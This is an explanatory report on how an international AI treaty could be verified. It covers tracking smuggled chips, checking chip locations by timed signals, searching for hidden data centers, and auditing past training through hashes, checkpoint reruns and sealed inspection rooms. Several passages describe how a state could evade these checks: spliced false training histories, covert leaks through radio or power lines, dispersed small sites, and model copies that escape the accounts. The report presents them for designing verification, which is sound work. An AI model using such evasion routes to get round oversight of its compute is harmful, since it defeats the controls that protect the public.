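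According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia has said that the chip diversion uncovered by authorities and the press is insignificant, and tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. But the detected cases leave out any that investigators missed, just as a list of exposed enrichment plants leaves out those still hidden.

Smugglers hide these chips from the American government, but not necessarily from the Chinese government. A Chinese declaration that included them would confirm that Chinese companies had evaded American law and could expose their suppliers. South Africa withheld shipping documents for a similar reason. Iraq lost credibility when it corrected its declarations. An agreement could reduce the problem by letting states declare chips smuggled in the past without penalty, though American prosecutors and senators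 might not accept that.

Diverted chips would also be missing from the country they were first sold to. If Nvidia sold 50,000 chips to buyers in Malaysia and 10,000 went on to China, a count in Malaysia would come up 10,000 short. Inspectors could find this shortfall only if Malaysia also took part, so a declaration by the United States and China alone would be much harder to check than one that included the countries where chips are resold.

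Published AI models provide a separate test. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* describes how the American researcher Will Depue identifies the kind of chip a developer used to create a model's starting values, the random numbers that training then adjusts. Different chips generate these numbers in different patterns, and traces can survive training. Depue exactly reproduced 445 rows of a DeepSeek model's starting values on a Blackwell chip, but not on an H100. He found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies, although the United States restricts exports of Blackwells to China. He also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and it was right each time.

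Like the uranium particles at Natanz, this evidence can contradict a declaration, in this case one that lists no chips of a given type. It cannot show how many chips there were or where they were, and the companies might have rented them abroad. A developer that knows about the test can also avoid detection by generating the starting values on a different chip or keeping the model private.

### Asking a chip where it is

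After an initial count, inspectors would need to check that the chips had not been moved. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to do this. Inspectors could install cameras and visit data centers, and could start immediately if governments let them in. Or the chips could report their own locations. Outsiders would then not need to enter a data center, and the reports might reveal only each chip's general area.

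The leading method for the second option times a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key that only it holds. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300,000 km in a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A chip that had moved from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, over 4,000 km away, could not answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 26 milliseconds. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that officials can use the delay to rule out that a chip is farther away than it should be. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network also causes delays.

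CSET compared timed signals with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, satellite positioning and inference from network connections. It judged that only physical inspections and timed signals were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still says the signals have serious limitations, and recommends using inspections to follow up suspicious cases.

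Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could impersonate the chip from anywhere, so Scher and Thiergart think the chips would need better tamper protection. That matters more for a treaty than for export control, because the cheat would be a government with its own laboratories. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects in *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that nobody has tested location methods at scale. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a less intrusive variant in which neighboring systems check that they are still together, without revealing where. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This might suit a state that feared giving an attacker its coordinates, but a state could still move a whole data center undetected.

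IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining timed signals with a central registry of chips. Without a registry, nobody would notice that a chip had never answered. Even with one, if 1% of the 930,000 chips in the example were broken, unplugged or under repair on a given day, inspectors would have 9,300 silent chips to ask about. That many H100s could perform GPT-4's estimated training computation in under 90 days.

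### What American law would require

The United States is close to requiring some of this for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted regular on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep secure control of the chips, or timed signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it, but never said so in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). In June, an amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would have had the government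 first assess which mechanisms worked and what they cost.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for locating its processors. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also make physical checks, but that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties. Three days later the bill received the last approval it needed from a committee chairman, who agreed to include it in the annual defense package. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century, but as of 4 December it had not passed this one.

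As Eastland describes it, the final bill allows either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". CSET found that inventory software was not secure enough, so exporters may be able to comply using a method that a determined smuggler could defeat. The law would also cover only chips that leave the United States, so it would give Washington evidence about other countries' chips without giving those countries any about American ones. It would not cover chips that China makes.

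Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter system next year, in which an advanced processor would have to verify its license before connecting. This would affect undeclared chips too, because a chip without a license would not work. But whoever issued the licenses could shut down another country's data centers, and China would be very unlikely to accept the United States having that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

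### How many chips would matter?

A chip treaty would need a unit like the IAEA's significant quantity, so that inspectors know which gaps to pursue. Baker and colleagues focus on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites.

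One way to set the unit is to start from the training run the treaty is meant to prevent. If F is the size of the run in FLOP, s the speed of a chip, u the share of that speed it achieves and T the time before anyone would notice, the number of chips needed is

N = F / (s × u × T)

With H100s at 30% of their peak speed, this gives the following results.

| Size of the training run | Chips needed if inspectors would notice within 90 days | Chips needed if it would take them a year |
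|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4, estimated) | 8,600 | 2,100 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 43,000 | 10,600 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, estimated) | 214,000 | 53,000 |

Faster detection raises the number of chips a cheating state would need, so frequent checks can partly make up for an inaccurate balance. If detection took a year, inspectors enforcing a treaty that limited runs to 10²⁶ FLOP would have to detect a gap of about 10,600 chips. To do that with a 5% chance of missing the gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would need a standard error of about 3,200 chips. The balance in the example has a standard error nine times as large, so they could reliably detect only a gap of about 95,000 chips.

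The unit would also have to keep shrinking. A significant quantity of uranium depends on the physics of a chain reaction, which does not change, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls as researchers find better methods. Today, the 30,000 missing chips would need 21 months to train a model as capable as Grok 4. If the computation needed fell by two thirds each year, they would need seven months a year from now and about ten weeks the year after, so a gap that the parties had agreed to ignore would become dangerous even if it did not grow.

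A limit on training would also miss some uses of hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that governments may later need to limit the running of finished models too. A state that had already trained or stolen a powerful model could copy it onto undeclared chips and run it the same day.

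## Searching for AI data centers that were never declared

If inspectors could not account for 30,000 of a state's AI chips, they would want to know whether the chips were running somewhere. Running chips are harder to hide than stored ones because they need electricity and give off heat. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would draw 13 MW, as much as about 12,000 American homes, and the 30,000 missing chips would draw 39 MW. Other estimates imply 10 to 15 MW for 10,000 chips.

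### What a data center gives away

The sizes in this table are numbers of H100s, or of other chips with the same combined speed.

| Sign | What it can reveal | What else looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A steady load of 10 MW or more, from about 10,000 chips | Factories and ordinary data centers |
| Cooling and heat | Cooling towers, at about 10,000 chips or more | For smaller sites, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
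| Construction | A new site of 50 MW or more, about 40,000 chips | Warehouses |
| Network links | Several sites training one model together, with no published minimum size | Cloud services that move a lot of data |
| Suppliers and payments | Large purchases of chips and cooling equipment | Purchases for legitimate data centers |
| Staff | Projects that need many specialists | Commercial AI work |

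An analyst who noticed an unexplained 13 MW load would still have to find out what was using it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers drawing more than 10 MW. More than 80% of data center electricity goes to work other than AI. A state could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that at least 100 naval reactors already produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts each.

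Power will also become a weaker sign as chips and training methods improve. Each year, new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt, and the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two thirds. If both trends held and a state could get the newest chips, a training run that needs 130 MW today would need 27 MW in a year and less than 6 MW in two.

Cooling equipment is more distinctive. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it would normally use large cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so large towers beside a small building would look odd. But at that rate, a region with 100,000 smaller buildings would have 3,000 with a cooling tower of some kind, and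 analysts would need another sign to shorten the list. A site with 1,000 chips could use the same air-cooled machines as a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. They acknowledge that a state could put a data center underground or carry the heat elsewhere.

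Network links and payments leave traces too, though nobody has estimated how small a site they could expose. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centers, which requires fast connections between them, but researchers are finding ways to train with less traffic. Payments may be easier to notice, since 10,000 chips would cost $375 million at the $37,500 a chip implied by the Indian smuggling case. Governments could look for such sums in bank and customs records, but might miss them if the buyer used front companies or chips made at home.

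### What satellites have found

Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centers by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images. It often learns where to look from news reports, company documents or building permits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the data centers holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. That figure is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites, whose owners mostly weren't hiding them.

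404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI acknowledges it will miss obscure sites that nobody has written about, and that many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. A 100 MW site could run about 77,000 H100s, so a hidden site with the 30,000 missing chips would be well below that size.

Satellite images are better for checking a known site than for finding an undeclared one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 show construction clearings there, five months before the company Khazna announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations. The images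 could test the company's claim, but they were much less useful for checking that no site had been left out. The report concludes that such images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch.

Satellites cannot confirm a chip count either. Epoch AI used cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis at 200 to 500 MW. That is consistent with the expected 300 MW, but at 1.3 kW per chip, the range corresponds to about 150,000 to 385,000 H100s.

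The best test of whether a search could find an unknown site comes from a program that AI researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Nobody had tried to disguise these sites, and four is a very small sample.

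### How likely is a search to find a secret site, and how soon?

None of these studies gives a probability or a time, though Koopmanschap and Barten come closest. They judge that searchers could find most sites of about 10,000 chips or more if nobody was hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to find. If a state was hiding its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret one of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They took the 10,000 threshold from Clymer's results alone, and note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

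They also put a rough upper limit on a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That limit is very loose, since a million chips is more than 30 times the gap in the example.

The chance of finding a hidden data center in time depends partly on how long the state takes to build it. A purpose-built data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from planning to opening. Suppose analysts have a 5% chance of finding the site each month. If the state spent 24 months building it and three months training a model, the analysts would have a 75% chance of finding it before training ended. If the state instead spent six months installing its chips in an existing building before the same three months of training, they would have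 a 37% chance. The 5% is invented, but the comparison shows why a search that works well against new construction could fail against a converted warehouse. Searchers also have a reason to start early, because most of the chances to notice a site come before it is running.

### Underwater data centers

A state could also try to hide a data center on the seabed, where the water would cool it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reviews the underwater data centers that companies have built or announced, and gives rough estimates of what a training cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need and how others might detect it.

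Such a cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each. Microsoft's best-known underwater capsule, which sat off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, drew 0.24 MW. Teague and his coauthors think a state could supply the power and cooling fairly easily but would struggle with maintenance. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, which they can't do in a sealed capsule. The state would need a lot of spare equipment and would have to accept long delays.

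Once the cluster was running, satellites would probably not notice its heat. The water above it would warm by roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × h)

where P is the heat released, c the heat that a cubic meter of water absorbs per degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and h the depth over which the water mixes. For 150 MW in nearly still water, with a current of 0.005 meters per second, a cluster 300 meters wide and mixing over 35 meters, the result is about 0.7 °C. That would be noticeable, since natural variation in the calmer ocean basins is 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Along most open coasts, stronger currents would dilute the heat until it was lost in this variation.

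Underwater microphones might work slightly better, because electrical transformers hum steadily at 100 or 120 Hz. But a microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 km of the cluster, which usually means inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would probably need sonar images of the seabed to confirm the source.

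Construction would be much easier to notice. The world has about 60 cable-laying ships, perhaps 20 to 30 of which can lay the power cables such a site needs, and few shipyards can build the capsules. Satellites can monitor the ships and the yards, but this would not reveal a site that the state had finished before anyone started looking.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could more easily hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building than underwater. This is convincing for a cluster of 100,000 chips, although they examined the alternatives on land only briefly. They did not estimate how easily anyone could find a small underwater site, and by their figures 5,000 chips would need only four or five capsules.

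### Searching for buildings or tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart rate satellite images, infrared images, human informants and financial tracking as highly feasible, and think governments could have each working within a year. A high rating means they know of no major technical obstacle to using the method, not that the method is likely to find something. They have low confidence in most of the ratings, which assume that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

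They nevertheless advise governments to rely mainly on tracking chips, because a state could divide a training run among many small sites. In their example, 100,000 chips are spread over 20 data centers of 5,000 each, and each site draws about 6 MW, less than any site that Clymer's program recognized. They think a government determined to cheat would pay the extra if this made training 30% more expensive. They also argue that a search for data centers would take inspectors into many buildings without AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

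Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about searches, because governments can use satellites, customs records and informants without the suspected state's permission and have decades of experience using them for other treaties.

The two sides partly agree. Scher and Thiergart think searches may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a state could spread its chips over small sites. The main question is how small a site can be and still be dangerous. If distributed training keeps improving, Scher and Thiergart have the better argument about new chips. But no tracking system can follow chips that went missing before it began, such as those smuggled into China, so governments would have to search for them.

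Splitting a cluster also gives searchers more chances to succeed. Suppose they have an 80% chance of finding a single site with all 30,000 missing chips. If the state instead uses six sites of 5,000 chips and the searchers have a 10% chance of finding each, they have a 47% chance of finding at least one. If their chance of finding each small site were above about 24%, the state would be safer with one large site. Finding one small site would account for only a sixth of the missing chips, but it would prove that the declaration was incomplete. The chance of finding at least one site would be lower than 47% if the state hid every site in the same way.

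### Insiders

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They regard satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence matter most for finding hidden sites, because a sensor in a declared data center provides no information about a building that inspectors don't know exists. Governments could also start using these three methods soon, whereas much of the equipment still needs development.

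Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it and when they are less loyal. If each insider has a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 39% with 500 insiders but only 5% with 50. Small sites have fewer insiders, so they are harder to find through whistleblowers as well as in overhead imagery.

Wasil and colleagues cite an American program that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case, three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But an engineer on a secret government project would risk prison for reporting it, and the state might prevent any contact with inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person, so that talking to an inspector would not mark anyone as an informant. A state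 could still coach its staff or threaten their families, which would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Informants can also lie, like the Iraqi defector who made up the mobile biological factories.

### How many inspections are enough?

Visiting a suspected site could settle the matter quickly, because inspectors could see whether it contained thousands of AI chips. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which one party names a place and the other has to let inspectors in. If the state had removed the chips, it might still have to explain why an ordinary warehouse had 13 MW of cooling. But inspections work only if access is fast. Iran kept inspectors out of the building at Parchin for three and a half years while workers altered it.

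Governments would also have to agree on how many visits to allow. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. The value of either number depended on how well intelligence could narrow down the places to visit:

| Suspicious places, one of them real | Chance of finding it with three visits | Chance with seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 12% |
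| 10 | 30% | 70% |

Three visits guided by good intelligence would be more useful than seven guided by poor intelligence. Governments would have to make a political choice about how high the chance of detection should be, as they did in 1963. Fear of spying would affect that choice again, because inspectors in a data center could learn where a country's computing is weakest and which buildings do military work.

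Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Governments would have to decide what size of secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of a treaty could keep raising new ways a state might cheat, and he warns of "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". He suggests that the parties test detection methods together before they negotiate, using agreed assumptions about cheating and independent checks of the results. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work before governments agreed on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in the 1990s, and Daley thinks governments will not have that much time with AI.

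He also argues that the parties need to catch a forbidden training run while it is under way. If inspectors reach a secret site after the state has trained a model and copied it elsewhere, they may find every missing chip but still have to work out what the chips were used for.

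## Whether a state's past AI computing can be reconstructed from records

Suppose inspectors find an undeclared data center. They can count its chips in a few days, but they also have to learn what the chips have been used for. IAEA inspectors were able to answer a similar question about South Africa's pilot enrichment plant because the AEC had kept daily logs for about fifteen years, and laboratories could date the paper and ink. A data center's logs are computer files, and whoever controls the computers can rewrite them and give them any date.

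### What a data center leaves behind

No treaty requires a state to keep the records below, so how long they last depends mostly on business habits and domestic law. A checkpoint is a snapshot of a model that developers save during training.

| Record | Who keeps it | How long | How easily someone could alter it | Who or what could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job schedules, showing which program ran on which chips | The operator | Until the operator deletes them | Very easily | Power records and staff |
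| Power bills | The utility and the operator | Usually years | Easily if the state controls the utility or the site makes its own power | Meters that inspectors installed |
| Network logs | The operator | Often only days for full copies of the traffic | Easily | Customers, or inspectors' own devices on the cables |
| Checkpoints | The developer | Until the developer deletes them | Easily, but a false set may not survive a rerun | Rerunning the training between them |
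| Chip purchase records | The buyer, the seller and customs offices | Usually years | The buyer's copy easily, a foreign seller's copy with difficulty | The seller |
| Staff testimony | The people who did the work | As long as they remember | By coaching or threats | Other staff and the files |

Job schedules are the closest equivalent of South Africa's operating logs, but power bills corroborate them less well than they corroborated the logs. The pilot plant did only one kind of work, so its electricity use showed how long it had run. An AI chip may run at between less than 1% and about 90% of its peak speed, according to Baker and colleagues, and the same bill could come from training a model or answering customers. If inspectors used electricity to estimate the work 100,000 H100s did over 90 days and were off by 5%, the error would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half of GPT-4's estimated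 training computation.

For training runs that have already finished, staff may be the best source of information. Developers have published the names of many possible witnesses, including 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Inspectors could choose whom to interview from such a list, whereas in 2003 they depended on Iraq to name its specialists. A secret project would publish no list. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI could take over some of the work, leaving fewer witnesses.

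### Sealing a record on the day

A cryptographic hash can date a computer file, much as the ink dated South Africa's logs. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. The IAEA used hashes in 2003 to protect its copies of Iraqi hard drives. If a developer sends inspectors the hash of a model checkpoint on the day it saves the file, the inspectors learn nothing about the model, but years later they can tell whether the file the developer shows them is the same one.

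The hash sets the latest date on which someone could have made the file. Inspectors can also set the earliest date by giving the developer a random number to include in the computation, because the developer could not have produced a result that depends on the number before receiving it.

Neither method works retroactively. If a state hashes training logs dated 2024 in 2026, the hashes prove only that the files existed in 2026, and the state could have written them the day before.

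### Testing a declared training run

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests a rule that developers hash every checkpoint and the training data that goes with it. Baker and colleagues describe how to rerun parts of the training. Together, their proposals would work like this:

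1. Before training starts, inspectors help choose the random numbers that set the model's starting values and the order of its training data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and sends the inspectors hashes of each checkpoint, the code and the data.
3. Afterwards, the inspectors pick pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random.
4. The developer brings the files for those pairs into a secured room, where the inspectors confirm that they match the hashes.
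5. Computers in the room repeat the training from the first checkpoint in each pair and compare the result with the second. Only the verdict leaves the room.

As with chip serial numbers, 100 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching a developer who faked 3% of the records. If the training run is divided into 1,000 segments, those checks rerun a tenth of the training. Dividing it into 10,000 shorter segments reduces that to 1%, but the developer must store ten times as many checkpoints. At the price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, storing 10,000 checkpoints of 1 terabyte each would cost $450,000.

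Rerunning an honestly recorded computation can still give a slightly different answer. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Cankaya argues that exactly repeating a run of a finished model requires five facts: the type of chip, the exact model, how the operator divided the work among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment.

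### Sealing a false history

A hash proves that a file has not changed since the developer sealed it, but the file could have been false from the start. A developer could join parts of two training runs and present them as one. Every segment would pass a rerun except the one containing the join, and if there are 1,000 segments, 100 random checks would find it only 10% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests that take little compute to be run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. Models also memorize their most recent training data best, so inspectors could test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data recorded just before it.

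A state could also cheat by writing "training" code that just loads a finished model, so inspectors would have to examine the code too. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defenses. The most powerful of them, a random data order, conflicts with methods in which the model generates its own data during training, because that data can't be shuffled in advance.

### The MIRI design for checking everyday use

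Cankaya's design deals mainly with running finished models. Simple devices on a data center's network cables would hash everything that passes in or out. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the traffic and a list identifying each part of it. The operator would also compute the same hashes, to check that the devices were sending out nothing but those hashes.

At any later time the inspectors could pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to bring the matching traffic into a sealed room inside the data center. The room would hold at least three computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each would rerun the work, and a verdict could leave the room only if all of them agreed. Cankaya prefers this to a computer that both sides trust, because arms control researchers spent three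 decades trying to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Faster chips that nobody trusts could do the heavy calculation, but they would not receive the operator's claimed answer, so they could not copy it.

As with declared chips, 3,000 clean checks would rule out a false share above 0.1% with 95% confidence, however many records there were. An operator that could not produce traffic matching a hash would fail the check. A rerun that gave a different answer would be harder to judge, because a technical fault could also cause the mismatch. Memory errors are unlikely to explain repeated failures, since 100,000 chips would have at most about six in 90 days at the rates Baker and colleagues cite. But software bugs may be more common, and Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a violation.

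### What works in 2026

Most of the parts exist only as research projects, and nobody has tested the whole system against a hostile state.

| Part | What researchers have shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing network traffic | Commercial devices copy traffic, and researchers have largely solved fast hashing | A finished product that resists tampering |
| Repeating a model's answers exactly | It works for a small model, Qwen3 4B | Speed |
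| Repeating parts of training | Limited experiments | Proven defenses against false histories |
| A mathematical proof of the computation, with no sealed room | A 13-minute proof covering about 2,000 words or word fragments, for a model with 13 billion parameters | Speed, and a way to reproduce rounding |
| The sealed room | Similar devices for examining nuclear warheads | A version for AI, including a safe way to supply its power |

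Checking training through network devices is harder than checking a finished model's answers. A few hundred chips can answer requests as a group, and text passes in and out over ordinary cables. In a large training run, all the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its fastest internal links. Engineers are still testing whether this is possible.

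Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits are $300 million and $30 million. They are targets based on what governments and companies might accept, and the draft does not estimate the full cost. Cankaya also wants the equipment installed within weeks or months, using existing supply chains. Baker and colleagues were more cautious in 2025, judging that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress.

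### Work outside the records

Cankaya assumes that inspectors already know where the data centers are. One reader objected that the system fails if a government and its companies can build others in secret, and that both sides would need a chip-tracking method they trusted. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but left it out of scope, and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

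Even in a known data center, random checks cover only recorded work. To look for unrecorded work, inspectors could fill the chips' memory with random data and demand pieces of it back at short notice. A machine running a hidden program would not have room for all the data. Cankaya estimates that this check would take tens of minutes for a group of chips, or hours if it included their storage drives.

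An operator might also smuggle results past the network devices by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second but could not realistically eliminate them. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The same rate is enough to send 125 characters of text a second, so capping leaks would hinder the theft of a model much more than its secret use.

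### Why copied models escape the accounts

A uranium balance works because a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, but a trained model is a file that can be copied without changing the original. Even if inspectors watched a developer delete a model and shred every chip that trained it, a copy could survive on a drive elsewhere. South Africa's bomb drawings posed the same problem because they could also be copied.

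Running a copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. A 1-terabyte model would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, and a search for data centers is unlikely to find so few. Records can show that a model once existed, and checks on monitored chips can show whether it is running there, but neither can show how many copies exist elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might keep every copy of a model encrypted, so that only chips with special security features could read it. This could help only if the model had been encrypted from its first checkpoint, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips' security features could withstand a determined attacker.

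### Records to start keeping now

The records also have to survive. Full network traffic takes up a lot of storage, and even a demanding American rule for civilian federal agencies, withdrawn in May 2026, required them to keep it for only 72 hours. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they will keep no data. Baker and colleagues would let operators delete usage data after perhaps a few days to protect privacy, although they estimate that storing it costs 0.01% or less of what processing it does. Cankaya wants operators to keep it longer because future software may detect violations that today's software misses. A hash is useless once the file behind it is gone, so keeping data longer is better for reconstructing past computing. A compromise would be to keep a small sample of files that an outsider had chosen from the hashes.

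A state that expects to need this evidence could begin without a treaty by keeping:

- a schedule for every declared chip and every hour, including idle time and repairs
- the code, data and regular checkpoints of each large training run
- the five facts needed to repeat the running of a finished model
- an outsider's random sample of the requests its models answered
- readings from power meters that the operator does not control
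- chip purchase, repair and scrapping records, by serial number
- the names of the staff on each large project

The state would have to hash these files every day and give the hashes to someone abroad or publish them, since hashes reveal nothing about the files' contents. Without inspectors' own devices on the cables, the hashes would be evidence of when the state wrote its records, but not of whether the records were complete. The hourly schedule would help, because a state hiding a project on a declared chip would have to write and hash a false entry for each hour, and a single witness or saved file could later contradict those entries.
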